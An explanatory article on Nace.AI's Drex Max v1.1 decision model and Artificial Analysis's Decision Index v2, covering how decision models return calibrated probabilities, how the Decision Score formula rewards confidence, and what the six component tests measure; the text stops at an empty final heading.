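# Drex Max v1.1 and the Artificial Analysis Decision Index

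## What was announced and what a decision model is

Drex Max v1.1 is a decision model from Nace.AI, a company in Palo Alto, California. A decision model is an AI model that takes a question with a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each answer, without writing any text. Software agents (programs that work through a job in many steps with little supervision) use decision models for the quick choices along the way. On 8 November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 2 of its Decision Index, which combines six tests of decision-making into one score from 0 to 100. Drex Max v1.1 scored 73 and came first among decision models.

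Drex Max led only among decision models. Some language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots, scored higher on the same index. Drex Max's lead over the next decision model was under one point, and by 7 December a newer model, SubQ Snap 1.3, led the revised index (v2.1) with 77, according to Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026). Drex Max's score of 73 comes from Artificial Analysis' own tests, not from a claim by Nace.AI.

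### From a message to a set of probabilities

To illustrate what a decision model does, Artificial Analysis uses a message from an angry customer whose payouts have been failing for three days and whose rent is due tomorrow. Before anyone replies, the company receiving it has to decide which team should handle the message, whether it is urgent and how upset the customer is.

The company's software sends the message to the model together with those three questions. Most of the field now uses much the same request format, which Park (2026), in *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시*, sets out field by field. The message goes into a field called "state", which can hold plain text or structured data such as a customer record. Each question has a type, an instruction and the permitted answers, usually with a short description of each. "Billing", for instance, might carry the note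 that it covers charges, invoices and refunds. There are three types of question:

| Type | What it asks | In the payouts example | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which option? | Billing, technical or account team? | A probability for each team |
| Noul (yes/no) | Is this true? | Is it urgent? | One probability between 0 and 1 |
| Score | How much? | Calm, frustrated or angry? | A probability for each level, and a position on the scale |

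A single call returns all three answers. Artificial Analysis gives no numbers for its example, but Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer on the first model of this kind, records a run on a very similar ticket. The model assigned a probability of 0.97 to the billing team, 0.89 to the customer needing a reply that day, and 0.07 to the customer asking for a refund.

The question about mood had four levels: calm, mildly annoyed, frustrated and angry. "Frustrated" had the highest probability, 0.66, and the position on the scale was 2.34. The position is the average of the level numbers, counted from 0 and weighted by their probabilities. Since 0.66 × 2 + 0.34 × 3 = 2.34, practically all the remaining probability must have been on "angry". A program that used only the top answer would have missed a one-in-three chance that the customer was angry.

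According to Artificial Analysis, the software using the model usually acts on an answer when the confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the question to a person or a more capable model (escalation). With a threshold of 0.9, the software would send the ticket above to billing automatically but escalate the question about a same-day reply, which had a confidence of 0.89.

This only works if the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers given at 80% probability turn out to be right. The Decision Index rewards both calibration and correctness.

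The fixed list also prevents a model from inventing an answer, such as sending a ticket to a team that does not exist. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the launch post for the first such model, claims that it "can't hallucinate", which is true in this sense. But the model can still give the wrong team a probability of 0.97, and if the right answer is missing from the list, all the probability goes to wrong answers. Developers can reduce this problem by offering an option such as "I don't know", and the index includes tests of whether models choose it.

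### The same job with a language model

Language models can sort tickets too. The developer asks for a structured output, which is text in a preset format, such as a set of named fields. The model writes this text piece by piece, and a program then extracts the answers. In Artificial Analysis' illustration, the result is "Billing", "Yes" and "Angry", with no indication of whether "Angry" was nearly certain or a guess. A developer can also ask for a confidence figure, but the model generates that figure as text too.

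Jevals gave its ticket to a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, as an ordinary text prompt. Gemini gave the same answers as the decision model to all four questions, but it took 1.38 seconds instead of 0.45 and returned a bulleted list without probabilities. One ticket proves little about accuracy, but it does illustrate how the two kinds of model differ. A decision model may well pick the same option as a language model, while answering sooner and providing a probability that software can act on.

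The two kinds of model are similar in that a language model also computes probabilities. It reads its input, assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. An answer of fifty tokens therefore takes about fifty passes through the network, one after another.

To turn such a model into a single-pass scorer, a developer stops it after the first pass and looks only at the permitted answers. If the network gives option *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, the usual conversion is

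P(option *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the options on the list, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The raw scores can come from the tokens that stand for the options, or from a new output layer that the developer attaches for the purpose. In either case the model normally needs more training on examples of decisions. A network trained to continue text will not necessarily favour the right option, and its probabilities may be badly calibrated even when it does.

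The best-documented case is Microsoft-Decision-1, which Microsoft released on 9 October 2026. Srivastava (2026) explains in *Microsoft-Decision-1* that the company took Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter text model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further ("post-training") for "single-pass decision scoring". That phrase could describe either source of raw scores. According to Park's summary of Microsoft's model card, the training data consisted of public datasets and synthetic data made by Microsoft, with no customer data. Microsoft has not released the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

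The extra training turned a general-purpose model into one specialised for answering yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and rating scales, and for grading another AI system's work against a rubric. *Microsoft's new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that Microsoft did not design it for open-ended writing, conversation, translation or summarisation.

Forty days later, Microsoft (2026) repeated the process with a different text model, building Decision-1.1 on Google's Gemma 4 26B A4. It also added image input and a custom inference engine (the software that runs the model). The speed of the switch suggests that the method does not depend much on the choice of text model.

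### Jev and the models that followed

The category was less than two months old when Drex Max took first place. It began with Jev, from the San Francisco company TypeSafe AI. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) dates the announcement to 15 September 2026, although TypeSafe's own post is dated the 14th. Diogo Almeida, Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng founded the company in 2024 and worked in secret for two years. Almeida, the chief executive, previously worked at OpenAI on the training methods that led to ChatGPT.

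TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One model", echoing the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking. Almeida describes a new model architecture, a "parallel sampler" for efficiency and a training method named Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. Microsoft later took a different approach. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Judging by the method's name, the score here depends on the stated probability as well as the answer.

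Others followed almost at once. By 20 September, Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) had results for 21 systems. Several were ordinary language models included for comparison, and many of the rest were open imitations with names like OpenJev. On 7 October, Bennett's *Decision model benchmark* (2026) compared eight decision models. Around the same time, the US company Liquid AI released d1, and OpenAI announced a Decisions API for other companies' software to request decisions from its models. Microsoft came next, and by 23 October the Chinese firm Ant Digital Technologies had released two models, according to EconoTimes' *Ant Digital Technologies Introduces Decision Model With 27B Benchmark Lead* (2026). By mid-November, the index's charts covered thirteen companies, including TypeSafe and Nace.AI.

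Two things probably made this rush possible. First, good text models were already available to retrain. Dong, in *微软新模型底座是阿里Qwen，超六成决策模型都基于Qwen开发*, cites an October count of 129 open decision models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers had built 84 of them, about 65%, on Alibaba's Qwen.

The second is the common request format. Microsoft used the same fields as TypeSafe and the same web address ending, "/systemone". According to Park's comparison, a developer could move a request from Jev to Microsoft's model by changing the address, the credentials and the model name, though the code that reads the reply would need checking. A newcomer could therefore offer its model to Jev's customers without requiring them to rewrite much code.

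These models also had an obvious use in agents, which constantly face small questions such as whether to retry or stop, which tool to use next, and whether an output passes. Smith (2026) notes in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* that sending each question to a top language model is slow and expensive. Microsoft says a single workflow involves hundreds of these decisions. It proposes that a decision model choose what should happen next and a language model do the parts that need reasoning or writing.

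### Nace.AI and Artificial Analysis

Nace.AI's business is automating professional work, beginning with finance, audit and compliance, and it moved into selling decision models later. In May 2026 it announced $21.5 million in seed funding in a press release, *Nace.AI Secures $21.5M to Build a Metamodel That Autonomously Runs Enterprise Workflows*. Walden Catalyst led the round, and General Catalyst took part. The release identifies Dos Baha as founder and chief executive. In it, a partner at Walden Catalyst also mentions backing "Zhanibek" and "Sudha", without giving surnames.

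The product Nace.AI launched with the funding uses more than a hundred specialised agents to work through a company's files and draft documents such as audits, risk assessments and compliance reports. Human experts then check and sign off the drafts. Nace.AI describes the work as 90% automated and 10% human review.

The product is based on a technology the company calls the MetaModel, which turns a client's policies and procedures into small language models for that client's work. According to IT Digest, an earlier version, MetaModel 1, also produced lightweight models for particular tasks, some of which could run on ordinary processors without specialised AI chips.

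Artificial Analysis describes itself as an independent provider of AI benchmarking and insights. Its work includes hourly speed tests of commercial language models, public votes on which model's output people prefer, and a premium research service for businesses. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) also calls it independent, and regularly cites its Intelligence Index, a ranking of language models. For the Decision Index, the firm chooses the tests, runs them and publishes the scores.

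### What Nace.AI has disclosed about Drex Max

Very little about the design of Drex Max v1.1 is public. Artificial Analysis reports the model's running cost and time, and that a document's input is billed once for all the questions about it. The firm gives no parameter count, architecture, base model or training method. Some competitors' names, such as Mammoth 27B, appear to include a parameter count, but Drex Max's does not.

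The billing rule would suit a model that reads a document once and answers every question together, but it does not establish that the model works this way, because a company can set its prices however it likes.

The MetaModel is also a poor guide to how Drex Max was built. Nace.AI describes it in terms of small language models fitted to a single client's procedures, and the funding release does not mention Drex Max. Qwen is popular among open decision models, but that does not show what Nace.AI used. Drex Max could have a new architecture or be a retrained text model. Jev and Microsoft-Decision-1 differ in this way, yet they accept nearly identical requests.

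## How the Decision Score rewards confidence

Artificial Analysis can score Drex Max without knowing how Nace.AI built it. On five of the six tests in the index, the scoring rule needs only two facts about each question: the probability the model gave its chosen answer, and whether that answer was right. The rule turns them into the Decision Score, a number from 0 to 100. (The sixth test, AA-Symmetry, has its own measure and makes up 15% of the index.)

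### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's most probable option is correct. It doesn't measure confidence, so a right answer at 0.51 counts as much as one at 0.99.

For a calibrated model, the stated probability matches the share of right answers at every level of *p*:

P(right | stated probability = *p*) = *p*.

A model is overconfident if only half of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 are right. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) notes that calibration is a property of groups of predictions and does not guarantee that any one answer is correct. A common measure of calibration is the calibration error, which Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compute in *Beyond Ranking* by sorting predictions into ten bins by probability, then averaging the gaps between the mean prediction and the observed rate in each bin.

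The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *c*)² over all questions, where *p* is the probability assigned to the chosen answer and *c* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given a probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

Under this version of the Brier score alone, a model that was always wrong would score almost perfectly if it gave its chosen answers probabilities near zero. Such low values do occur on AA-Paperclip, where *p* is the product of the probabilities of 15 answers about one document. If each answer has a probability of 0.9, *p* is only 0.21.

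Artificial Analysis closes the loophole by adding accuracy. Each question scores

50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²),

and the average over a whole test is 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score). Four cases show how the rule behaves:

| Probability of the chosen answer | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 92 | 32 |

Raising the stated probability from 0.6 to 0.9 gains 7.5 points if the answer is right and loses 22.5 if it is wrong. The higher figure therefore raises the expected score only if the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right.

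### Where the formula comes from

Artificial Analysis states that the Decision Score "measures the average payoff across all thresholds". It publishes the formula but not the short derivation that connects it to this statement.

Suppose a company's software acts on an answer when *p* is above a threshold *t* and otherwise escalates the question. Let escalating earn 0 points and acting earn 2(*c* − *t*), which is 2(1 − *t*) if the answer is right and −2*t* if it is wrong. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.3 points and a mistake loses 1.7, so one mistake cancels out between five and six right answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule without the factor of 2, which affects only the scale.

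With these payoffs, it makes sense to act on an answer only when its probability of being right, *q*, is greater than *t*, because the average payoff from acting is 2(*q* − *t*). A high threshold suits a company for which the harm from a mistake is large compared with the benefit of a right answer.

Now average the payoff over every threshold from 0 to 1. The software acts at all the thresholds below *p* and earns nothing at the rest, so the average is

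∫₀ᵖ 2(*c* − *t*) d*t* = 2*pc* − *p*².

Because *c* is either 0 or 1, *c*² equals *c*, so 2*pc* − *p*² equals *c* − (*p* − *c*)². The average payoff ranges from −1, if every answer is wrong at full confidence, to 1, if every answer is right at full confidence. Adding 1 and multiplying by 50 rescales it to 0–100 and gives the published formula.

Researchers had already used the same expression to train language models. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025) derives it as a reward for models that state a confidence with each answer, also by averaging over evenly spread thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) gives the same integral step by step. A developer could therefore train a decision model directly on the quantity the index measures.

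### Why accurate confidence earns the most

Suppose an answer has a probability *q* of being right and the model gives it a probability *p*. The expected score is

50 × (1 + 2*pq* − *p*²) = 50 × (1 + *q*² − (*p* − *q*)²).

Only the last term depends on *p*, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. The model therefore gets its highest average score, 50 × (1 + *q*²), by reporting the true chance. Statisticians call a rule with this property "strictly proper".

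The best expected score also rises with *q*, so a model gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that the combined reward no longer encourages correct answers if the Brier term is replaced by the logarithmic score, another common proper rule. With one point for a right answer plus the logarithmic score, an answer with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of about −0.3 at best, while an answer that is certainly wrong scores 0 at zero confidence. A model trained on that reward could do better by picking answers it was sure were wrong.

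If two models are both right 80% of the time, a well calibrated one that always gives its answers a probability of 0.8 scores 82, while one that always gives 0.99 scores about 80.2. The penalty for a gap between *p* and *q* is 50 × (*p* − *q*)², so it grows slowly at first. A confidence that is off by 10 percentage points lowers the score by half a point, which is little on a 100-point scale but could matter between models less than a point apart.

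### Why 73 does not mean 73% right

A model with zero confidence in every answer scores 50, whether its answers are right or wrong. The software in the derivation would escalate every question and gain nothing from the model. A score below 50 means that acting on the model's answers loses more than it gains on average. For example, a model that is always certain scores the same as its accuracy, so it scores 40 if it is right 40% of the time.

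A Decision Score of 73 can therefore reflect different levels of accuracy. A model that always reports 100% confidence must answer 73% of questions correctly to reach that score. A calibrated model needs only 68% if its confidence is the same on every question, and less if its confidence is higher on the questions it gets right.

Drex Max's 73 is an index score, so it also includes the Symmetry Score. Its headline metrics, the companion figures that ignore confidence, average 58. The later leader, SubQ Snap 1.3, has a similar gap, with an index score of 77 and a headline average of 64. The formula cannot convert one figure into the other because some headline metrics are not plain accuracy.

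### Clef and Celeris on the same documents

Artificial Analysis illustrates the effect of confidence with two models on AA-Paperclip. Clef, from Cloudflare, got every answer right on 36% of the documents, and Celeris-1.1 Decision did so on only 24%. Their Brier scores were 0.27 and 0.15. The formula gives the two models the same result:

- Clef: 50 × (1 + 0.36 − 0.27) = 54.5
- Celeris-1.1 Decision: 50 × (1 + 0.24 − 0.15) = 54.5

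Rounding in the published figures could move either result by about half a point.

Artificial Analysis attributes the tie to Celeris's better calibration. That is probably right, but the Brier scores alone overstate the difference in calibration. A model that is right on 36% of documents and gives every document a probability of 0.36 has a Brier score of 0.36 × 0.64, or about 0.23. A model that is right on 24% and gives every document a probability of 0.24 has a score of about 0.18. So about 0.05 of the 0.12 gap between the two Brier scores would exist even if both models always gave their average accuracy as the probability.

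Clef's Brier score of 0.27 is above its baseline, and Celeris's 0.15 is below its own. A calibrated model's Brier score can never exceed the baseline for its accuracy, so Clef must have been poorly calibrated on this test. It would have earned a Decision Score of 56.5 if it had given every document a probability of 0.36. Celeris scored more than the 52.9 it would have earned with a constant 0.24, so its confidence carried some information about which documents it had got right.

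An outside study also found Clef poorly calibrated. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 decision models as judges of other AI systems' responses. Clef had the highest calibration error, at 0.132. A model listed as DReX-Max, with no version number, had an error of 0.024, and Jev 1.14 had the lowest, at 0.019.

### What calibration leaves out

ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* explains that a calibrated model lets a company estimate average accuracy and choose a threshold without first checking whether any answers are correct. But calibration does not guarantee good decisions in individual cases, which depend on discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

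The post illustrates this with an image classifier that is right half the time and several methods of assigning confidence to its answers. The table adds the Decision Score each method would earn under Artificial Analysis's formula.

| Confidence on each half of the images | Share right in each half | Accuracy if a threshold selects the better half | Decision Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% and 50% | 50% (no better half to select) | 62.5 |
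| 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% and 40% | 60% | 63 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% and 20% | 80% | 67 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 80% and 20% | 80% | 60.5 |

The first three rows are perfectly calibrated, but the first is useless for deciding which images to escalate. The Decision Score rewards better discrimination, so the third row scores 4.5 points higher than the first.

The model in the last row is overconfident, but it separates good answers from bad exactly as well as the model in the third row. A company with checked examples could put the threshold at 0.8 and get the same results from either model. Without them, a company might see an average confidence of 0.8, act on every answer and be right only half the time. The Decision Score places the overconfident model last, below the one that cannot separate good answers from bad at all. That ranking suits a company that takes the probabilities at face value, but it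 undervalues the model for a company that can tune its own threshold.

Subramanian's tests show how useful discrimination can be. Jev or Perplexity's pplx-decider judged every item first, and a stronger language model, Claude Opus 5.5, took over when confidence was below a threshold chosen on separate data. On LLMBar, a test of judging which response follows an instruction, escalating 17% of items gave 91.7% accuracy, the same as Opus alone. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to verify correctness, escalating 60% of items gave 92.3%, against 94.4% for Opus alone. Escalation can correct only the mistakes that the first model makes with confidence below the threshold.

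### Calibration depends on the data

A good Brier score on the index's tests may not carry over to a customer's own questions. Molas argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* (2026) that no vendor can promise calibrated probabilities to everyone, because calibration depends on the data as well as the model.

Molas uses spam as an example, and the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a model is calibrated on mail that is half spam. Among the messages it scores at 0.7, there are 7 spam messages for every 3 genuine ones. If a company then uses the model on similar mail that is only 10% spam, there will be 27 genuine messages for every 7 spam messages with that score. The chance that a message scored at 0.7 is spam is then about 21%, not 70%.

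The evidence on Jev fits this argument. Its calibration error was tiny in Subramanian's judging tests. But when Zhuang and colleagues compared an earlier release with human ratings of search results, only 66% of the results it scored above 0.9 were relevant. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) also found that Jev's probabilities were well calibrated for choice questions but leaned too far towards yes for sets of yes/no labels, with a calibration error of 0.168.

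Overconfidence of this kind is often repairable. Zhuang and colleagues applied a standard correction, Platt scaling, which adjusts the log-odds of each probability with two numbers:

logit(*p*′) = *a* × logit(*p*) + *b*, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The number *a* stretches or squeezes the probabilities, and *b* moves them all up or down. Zhuang and colleagues fitted both on 2,257 human-rated pairs of queries and passages. The correction removed much of the error and also worked on a later year's queries and a new collection of documents. Since *a* is positive, the correction never changes the order of the answers, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination.

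### A company with one threshold

The Decision Score gives equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 1. This makes sense for a public index whose readers have different needs, but a single company may use only one threshold. For example, a company with a threshold of 0.7 would act on every answer from both of the 80% accurate models described above and get identical results. The whole 1.8-point gap between their scores comes from thresholds between 0.8 and 0.99, where a company would act on only the overconfident model's answers.

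Clef and Celeris are tied on the Decision Score, but a company that had to act on every document would clearly prefer Clef, which gets 36% right against Celeris's 24%. Because their averages across the thresholds are equal, Celeris must do better at some of the higher ones, which would suit a company that escalates doubtful documents.

Medical statisticians have argued over the same problem. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the link between the Brier score and averaging over thresholds back to 1966. Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that the average includes thresholds no doctor would consider, so the 2025 paper proposes averaging only over a plausible range.

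They tried this on predictions of breast cancer risk, where guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a risk threshold between 1.66% and 3%. They compared a standard model with a version tuned to a 2% threshold. Over all thresholds, the tuned model looked much worse, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263, but within the range that doctors use, it was better, at 0.000545 against 0.000662.

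Equal weighting is also not entirely neutral, because its effect depends on the units of the payoff. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes the Behavioral Alignment Score, which also averages evenly over thresholds. A right answer always earns 1, and a wrong answer at threshold *t* loses *t*/(1 − *t*). The best decision at each threshold is the same as under the Decision Score, but high thresholds count for far more. A wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence scores −1.4 and one given with 0.99 confidence scores −3.6, with no lower limit as confidence approaches 1. On the Decision Score, the same two mistakes score 9.5 and 1, and the worst possible result is 0. A company for which one confident mistake could be disastrous might reasonably prefer the Behavioral Alignment Score.

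Either choice encourages accurate confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that this holds for a family of rules that weight the thresholds differently, provided every threshold has some weight. Choosing the weights is therefore a judgement about which uses matter most.

The rule also treats all mistakes on a question alike, although missing an urgent message may do far more harm than flagging an ordinary one. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) gives a medical example. Jev had the lowest Brier score of five models on both benchmarks. But on one of them, it ranked fourth on a measure of decisions that weights each type of action equally, and it rarely chose to ask for missing information.

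*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026), written with Hamel Husain, recommends that users first decide which errors they can tolerate, then set thresholds using their own labelled examples. In its example, a model that looks for failures in an AI agent's work assigns a failure probability of 0.40 to all work with a real failure and 0.10 to all sound work. The model misses every failure at the usual threshold of 0.50 but makes no errors at 0.30. The Decision Score would treat each failure as a wrong "no failure" answer with a probability of 0.60 and give it 32 points.

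## What the six tests ask

The Decision Index is a weighted average of six tests. Artificial Analysis wrote three of them and adapted the other three from work by TypeSafe AI, the chipmaker NVIDIA, and an academic project called Humanity's Last Exam. The weights below apply to both v2 and v2.1.

| Test | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Paperclip | 30% | Make five decisions and extract ten facts from each document |
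| EvalSafe-O\*NET-AA | 15% | Make judgements about workplace documents |
| AA-Omniscience-Decision | 15% | Answer factual questions or choose "I don't know" |
| HLE-MultiChoice | 15% | Answer expert-level academic questions or decline |
| AA-Symmetry | 15% | Give the same answer when a question takes a different form |
| When2Call | 10% | Decide whether to use a software tool, and what to do if not |

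A model that gains 10 points on AA-Paperclip gains 3 points on the index, while the same improvement on When2Call adds only 1.

### AA-Paperclip

AA-Paperclip has 1,500 documents: resumes, receipts, invoices, and research papers on AI and machine learning. Each document has 15 questions, so a full run covers 22,500 answers. The questions are private, but an extraction question might be what total is due on an invoice, and a decision question might be whether the invoice needs a manager's approval. A decision model cannot write out the total, so it presumably has to pick it from a list of candidates.

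A document passes only if all 15 answers are right. Artificial Analysis reports these all-pass rates, with the two language models running at their maximum effort setting:

| Model | Type | Documents passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 92% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 86% |
| Drex Max v1.1 | Decision model | 63% |
| GLiDE v1.2 | Decision model | 62% |
| Decider v1.2 | Decision model | 55% |
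| Clef | Decision model | 36% |
| Celeris-1.1 Decision | Decision model | 24% |

Drex Max's lead over GLiDE on this test is roughly 15 documents, and a different selection of 1,500 could easily have reversed it. The gap to the language models is far too large to be reversed that way. By December, SubQ Snap 1.3 had reached 69%, still well short of Drex Max and GLiDE.

On individual answers, the gap looks small. Drex Max got 97% right and Haiku 99%. But if each answer has a 97% chance of being right and mistakes occur independently of one another, the chance of getting all 15 right is

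0.97¹⁵ ≈ 0.63,

which matches Drex Max's all-pass rate.

Most of the failures came from the decisions. Drex Max got all five decisions right on 71% of documents and all ten extractions right on 88%. Multiplying these rates gives about 62%, again close to the actual result. If the same difficult documents had caused both kinds of mistake, more documents would have passed, up to 71%.

The three percentages imply that about 25% of documents failed only on a decision, 8% only on an extraction and 4% on both. If mistakes are independent, Drex Max got about 93% of individual decisions and nearly 99% of individual extractions right, so it was roughly five times as likely to get a decision wrong as an extraction.

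### Why clustered mistakes raise the pass rate

For Haiku, the same calculation gives 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%. But 92% of documents passed, possibly because Haiku's mistakes cluster in a few of them. A model that misreads the layout of one invoice, for instance, may get several answers about it wrong, but only that one document fails.

To see how much this can matter, take 100 documents with 1,500 answers, of which 45 are wrong. Accuracy is 97% in every row of this table:

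| Where the 45 mistakes fall | Documents that pass |
|---|---|
| One in each of 45 documents | 55 |
| At random | About 63 |
| Three in each of 15 documents | 85 |
| Fifteen in each of 3 documents | 97 |

Rounding could also explain much of Haiku's result. An accuracy of 99.4% rounds to 99%, and 0.994¹⁵ is about 91%. The published figures are therefore too coarse to show how much Haiku's mistakes cluster.

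### What joint scoring does to the index

AA-Paperclip magnifies small differences between models because it treats a document as one decision. Suppose one model gets 97% of answers right and another gets 99% right, and each always reports its own accuracy as the probability that its answer is right. If Artificial Analysis scored each answer separately, the models' Decision Scores would be 97 and 99.

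If we instead score whole documents, using the actual pass rates of 63% and 92% and again assuming constant, accurate confidence, the scores are about 70 and 92. At a weight of 30%, that gap accounts for almost 7 points on the index. Haiku led Drex Max by only three or four points on the whole index, so Drex Max probably did better than Haiku on the other five tests taken together.

Joint scoring also magnifies misplaced confidence, because it uses the product of the 15 answer probabilities. A model that is right 97% of the time but reports 0.99 for each answer is slightly overconfident, and scoring the answers separately would lower its score by just 0.02 points. But its confidence in a whole document is 0.86, when the true chance is about 0.63. This gap lowers its AA-Paperclip score by about 2.6 points and its index score by 0.8, which could have changed the order at the top of the v2 table.

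The product can also be wrong even when every individual probability is right, because multiplying them assumes that mistakes are independent. If mistakes cluster, the product is too low. This effect is probably minor for the strongest models, since giving 0.86 confidence to documents that pass 92% of the time lowers the test score by only about 0.2 points.

Whether the all-pass rule is fair depends on how a company uses the answers. If its software pays invoices automatically, one wrong amount can make the other 14 answers worthless. But a company could also accept 14 answers and send the doubtful one to a person. At 97% accuracy, Drex Max made about 0.45 mistakes per document. All of them were in the 37% of documents that failed, which therefore averaged only 1.2 mistakes each. AA-Paperclip gives no credit for the correct answers in those documents.

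### EvalSafe-O\*NET-AA

This test is Artificial Analysis's implementation of a benchmark from TypeSafe AI, the company behind Jev. O\*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks each involves. The questions require judgements about workplace documents. For example, one question might be whether an incident report calls for a follow-up inspection.

A right answer shows that the model agrees with the answer key, so the score is only as reliable as the key. This matters more for O\*NET than for a receipt, where anyone can look up the total. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, criticises an evaluation of Jev for comparing Jev's answers with the average of two leading language models instead of with verified answers. If TypeSafe produced the O\*NET key in a similar way, a high score would partly measure agreement with language models, including their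 mistakes.

TypeSafe also has a commercial interest, since the index ranks Jev alongside its competitors. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so TypeSafe cannot influence the run, but it could still have chosen questions that suit its own model. Jev 1.14 did not make the top three on v2, so there is no obvious sign that any such choice helped.

### When2Call

Language models often use tools, which are functions a program makes available to them, such as a flight search or a calculator. Many earlier tests checked whether a model called the right tool with the right inputs. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) instead tests whether a model correctly decides if it should call a tool at all.

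Each item has a user's request, a set of available tools and a correct action. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), which uses the test to study how models choose actions, lists the four possibilities. With a flight-search tool available, they might look like this:

| Request | Correct action |
|---|---|
| "Find me a flight from Rome to Oslo on Friday" | Call the tool |
| "Find me a flight to Oslo on Friday" | Ask for the missing departure city |
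| "What is the capital of Norway?" | Answer directly |
| "Cancel my hotel booking" | Admit that the tools cannot do it |

The original test set has 3,652 multiple-choice examples, a format that suits decision models. Another 300 call for a written reply, which a language model has to judge. A right answer on a multiple-choice item shows that the model picked a sensible next step, but not that it could fill in the details an agent would also need, such as the dates and airports for a flight search.

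Ross and colleagues found that the leading tool-calling models of early 2025 had significant room for improvement. They also released a training set, and found that preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour a better response over a worse one, helped considerably more than ordinary fine-tuning. Developers of decision models can train on the same data. Some of the resulting gain would reflect skill at choosing actions, but some might come from familiarity with how these questions are written.

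### The two knowledge tests

AA-Omniscience-Decision is based on AA-Omniscience, a private benchmark that measures a model's knowledge and how often it makes up an answer. According to Artificial Analysis, the current version of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, which models answer in their own words and without tools. In the decision version, models choose from a list of answers or respond "I don't know".

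A right answer usually means that the model learned the fact in training, since it has no document to look it up in. A right answer here is weaker evidence of that than one on the parent benchmark, because recognising a fact on a list is easier than recalling it, and a guess is sometimes right. If each question has four possible answers, for example, a model that knows nothing and never declines will get about a quarter of them right.

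HLE-MultiChoice uses the text-only multiple-choice questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 questions written by subject experts around the world. The full set covers dozens of subjects, including mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences, and its answers are easy to verify but hard to find with a quick internet search. *ReThinker* (2026) counts 2,158 text-only questions and puts the multiple-choice share at 24%, which would leave about 520 for this test.

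Artificial Analysis classes HLE-MultiChoice as a reasoning test. A right answer can require several steps of specialist reasoning, and a decision model has to give it without writing out its working, so scores are low. Artificial Analysis reports that SubQ Snap 1.2, which scored 73 on the index, attempted half the questions and got 9% of the full set right. That is 18% of those it attempted, slightly worse than random guessing among five options. At that accuracy, a model's score depends more on when it declines to answer than on how well it reasons.

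### From v1 to v2

Version 1 of the index had four tests, each worth 25%. Artificial Analysis kept three of them at lower weights and dropped the fourth, WildGuardTest, which tests whether models can recognise harmful requests and responses.

| Test | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience-Decision | 25% | 15% |
| HLE-MultiChoice | 25% | 15% |
| When2Call | 25% | 10% |
| WildGuardTest | 25% | Removed |
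| AA-Paperclip | – | 30% |
| EvalSafe-O\*NET-AA | – | 15% |
| AA-Symmetry | – | 15% |

Artificial Analysis removed WildGuardTest because it was highly saturated, meaning models already scored so well that it barely distinguished between them. If every model scores between 95 and 97 on a test that makes up a quarter of the index, that test can separate their totals by at most half a point. But the removal leaves v2 with no dedicated test of jailbreak detection, which Almeida lists among Jev's uses. Jailbreaks are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules.

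The new tests also shifted the index towards documents. AA-Paperclip and EvalSafe-O\*NET-AA together make up 45% of v2, while academic and factual questions fell from half of the index to 30%. Of the two knowledge tests, HLE-MultiChoice gained an option to decline, and both now phrase that option in ten different ways. Because v2 also introduced the Decision Score, a model's v1 and v2 results are not comparable. A difference between them could come from the questions, the weights or the scoring rule rather than the model.

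### Private questions

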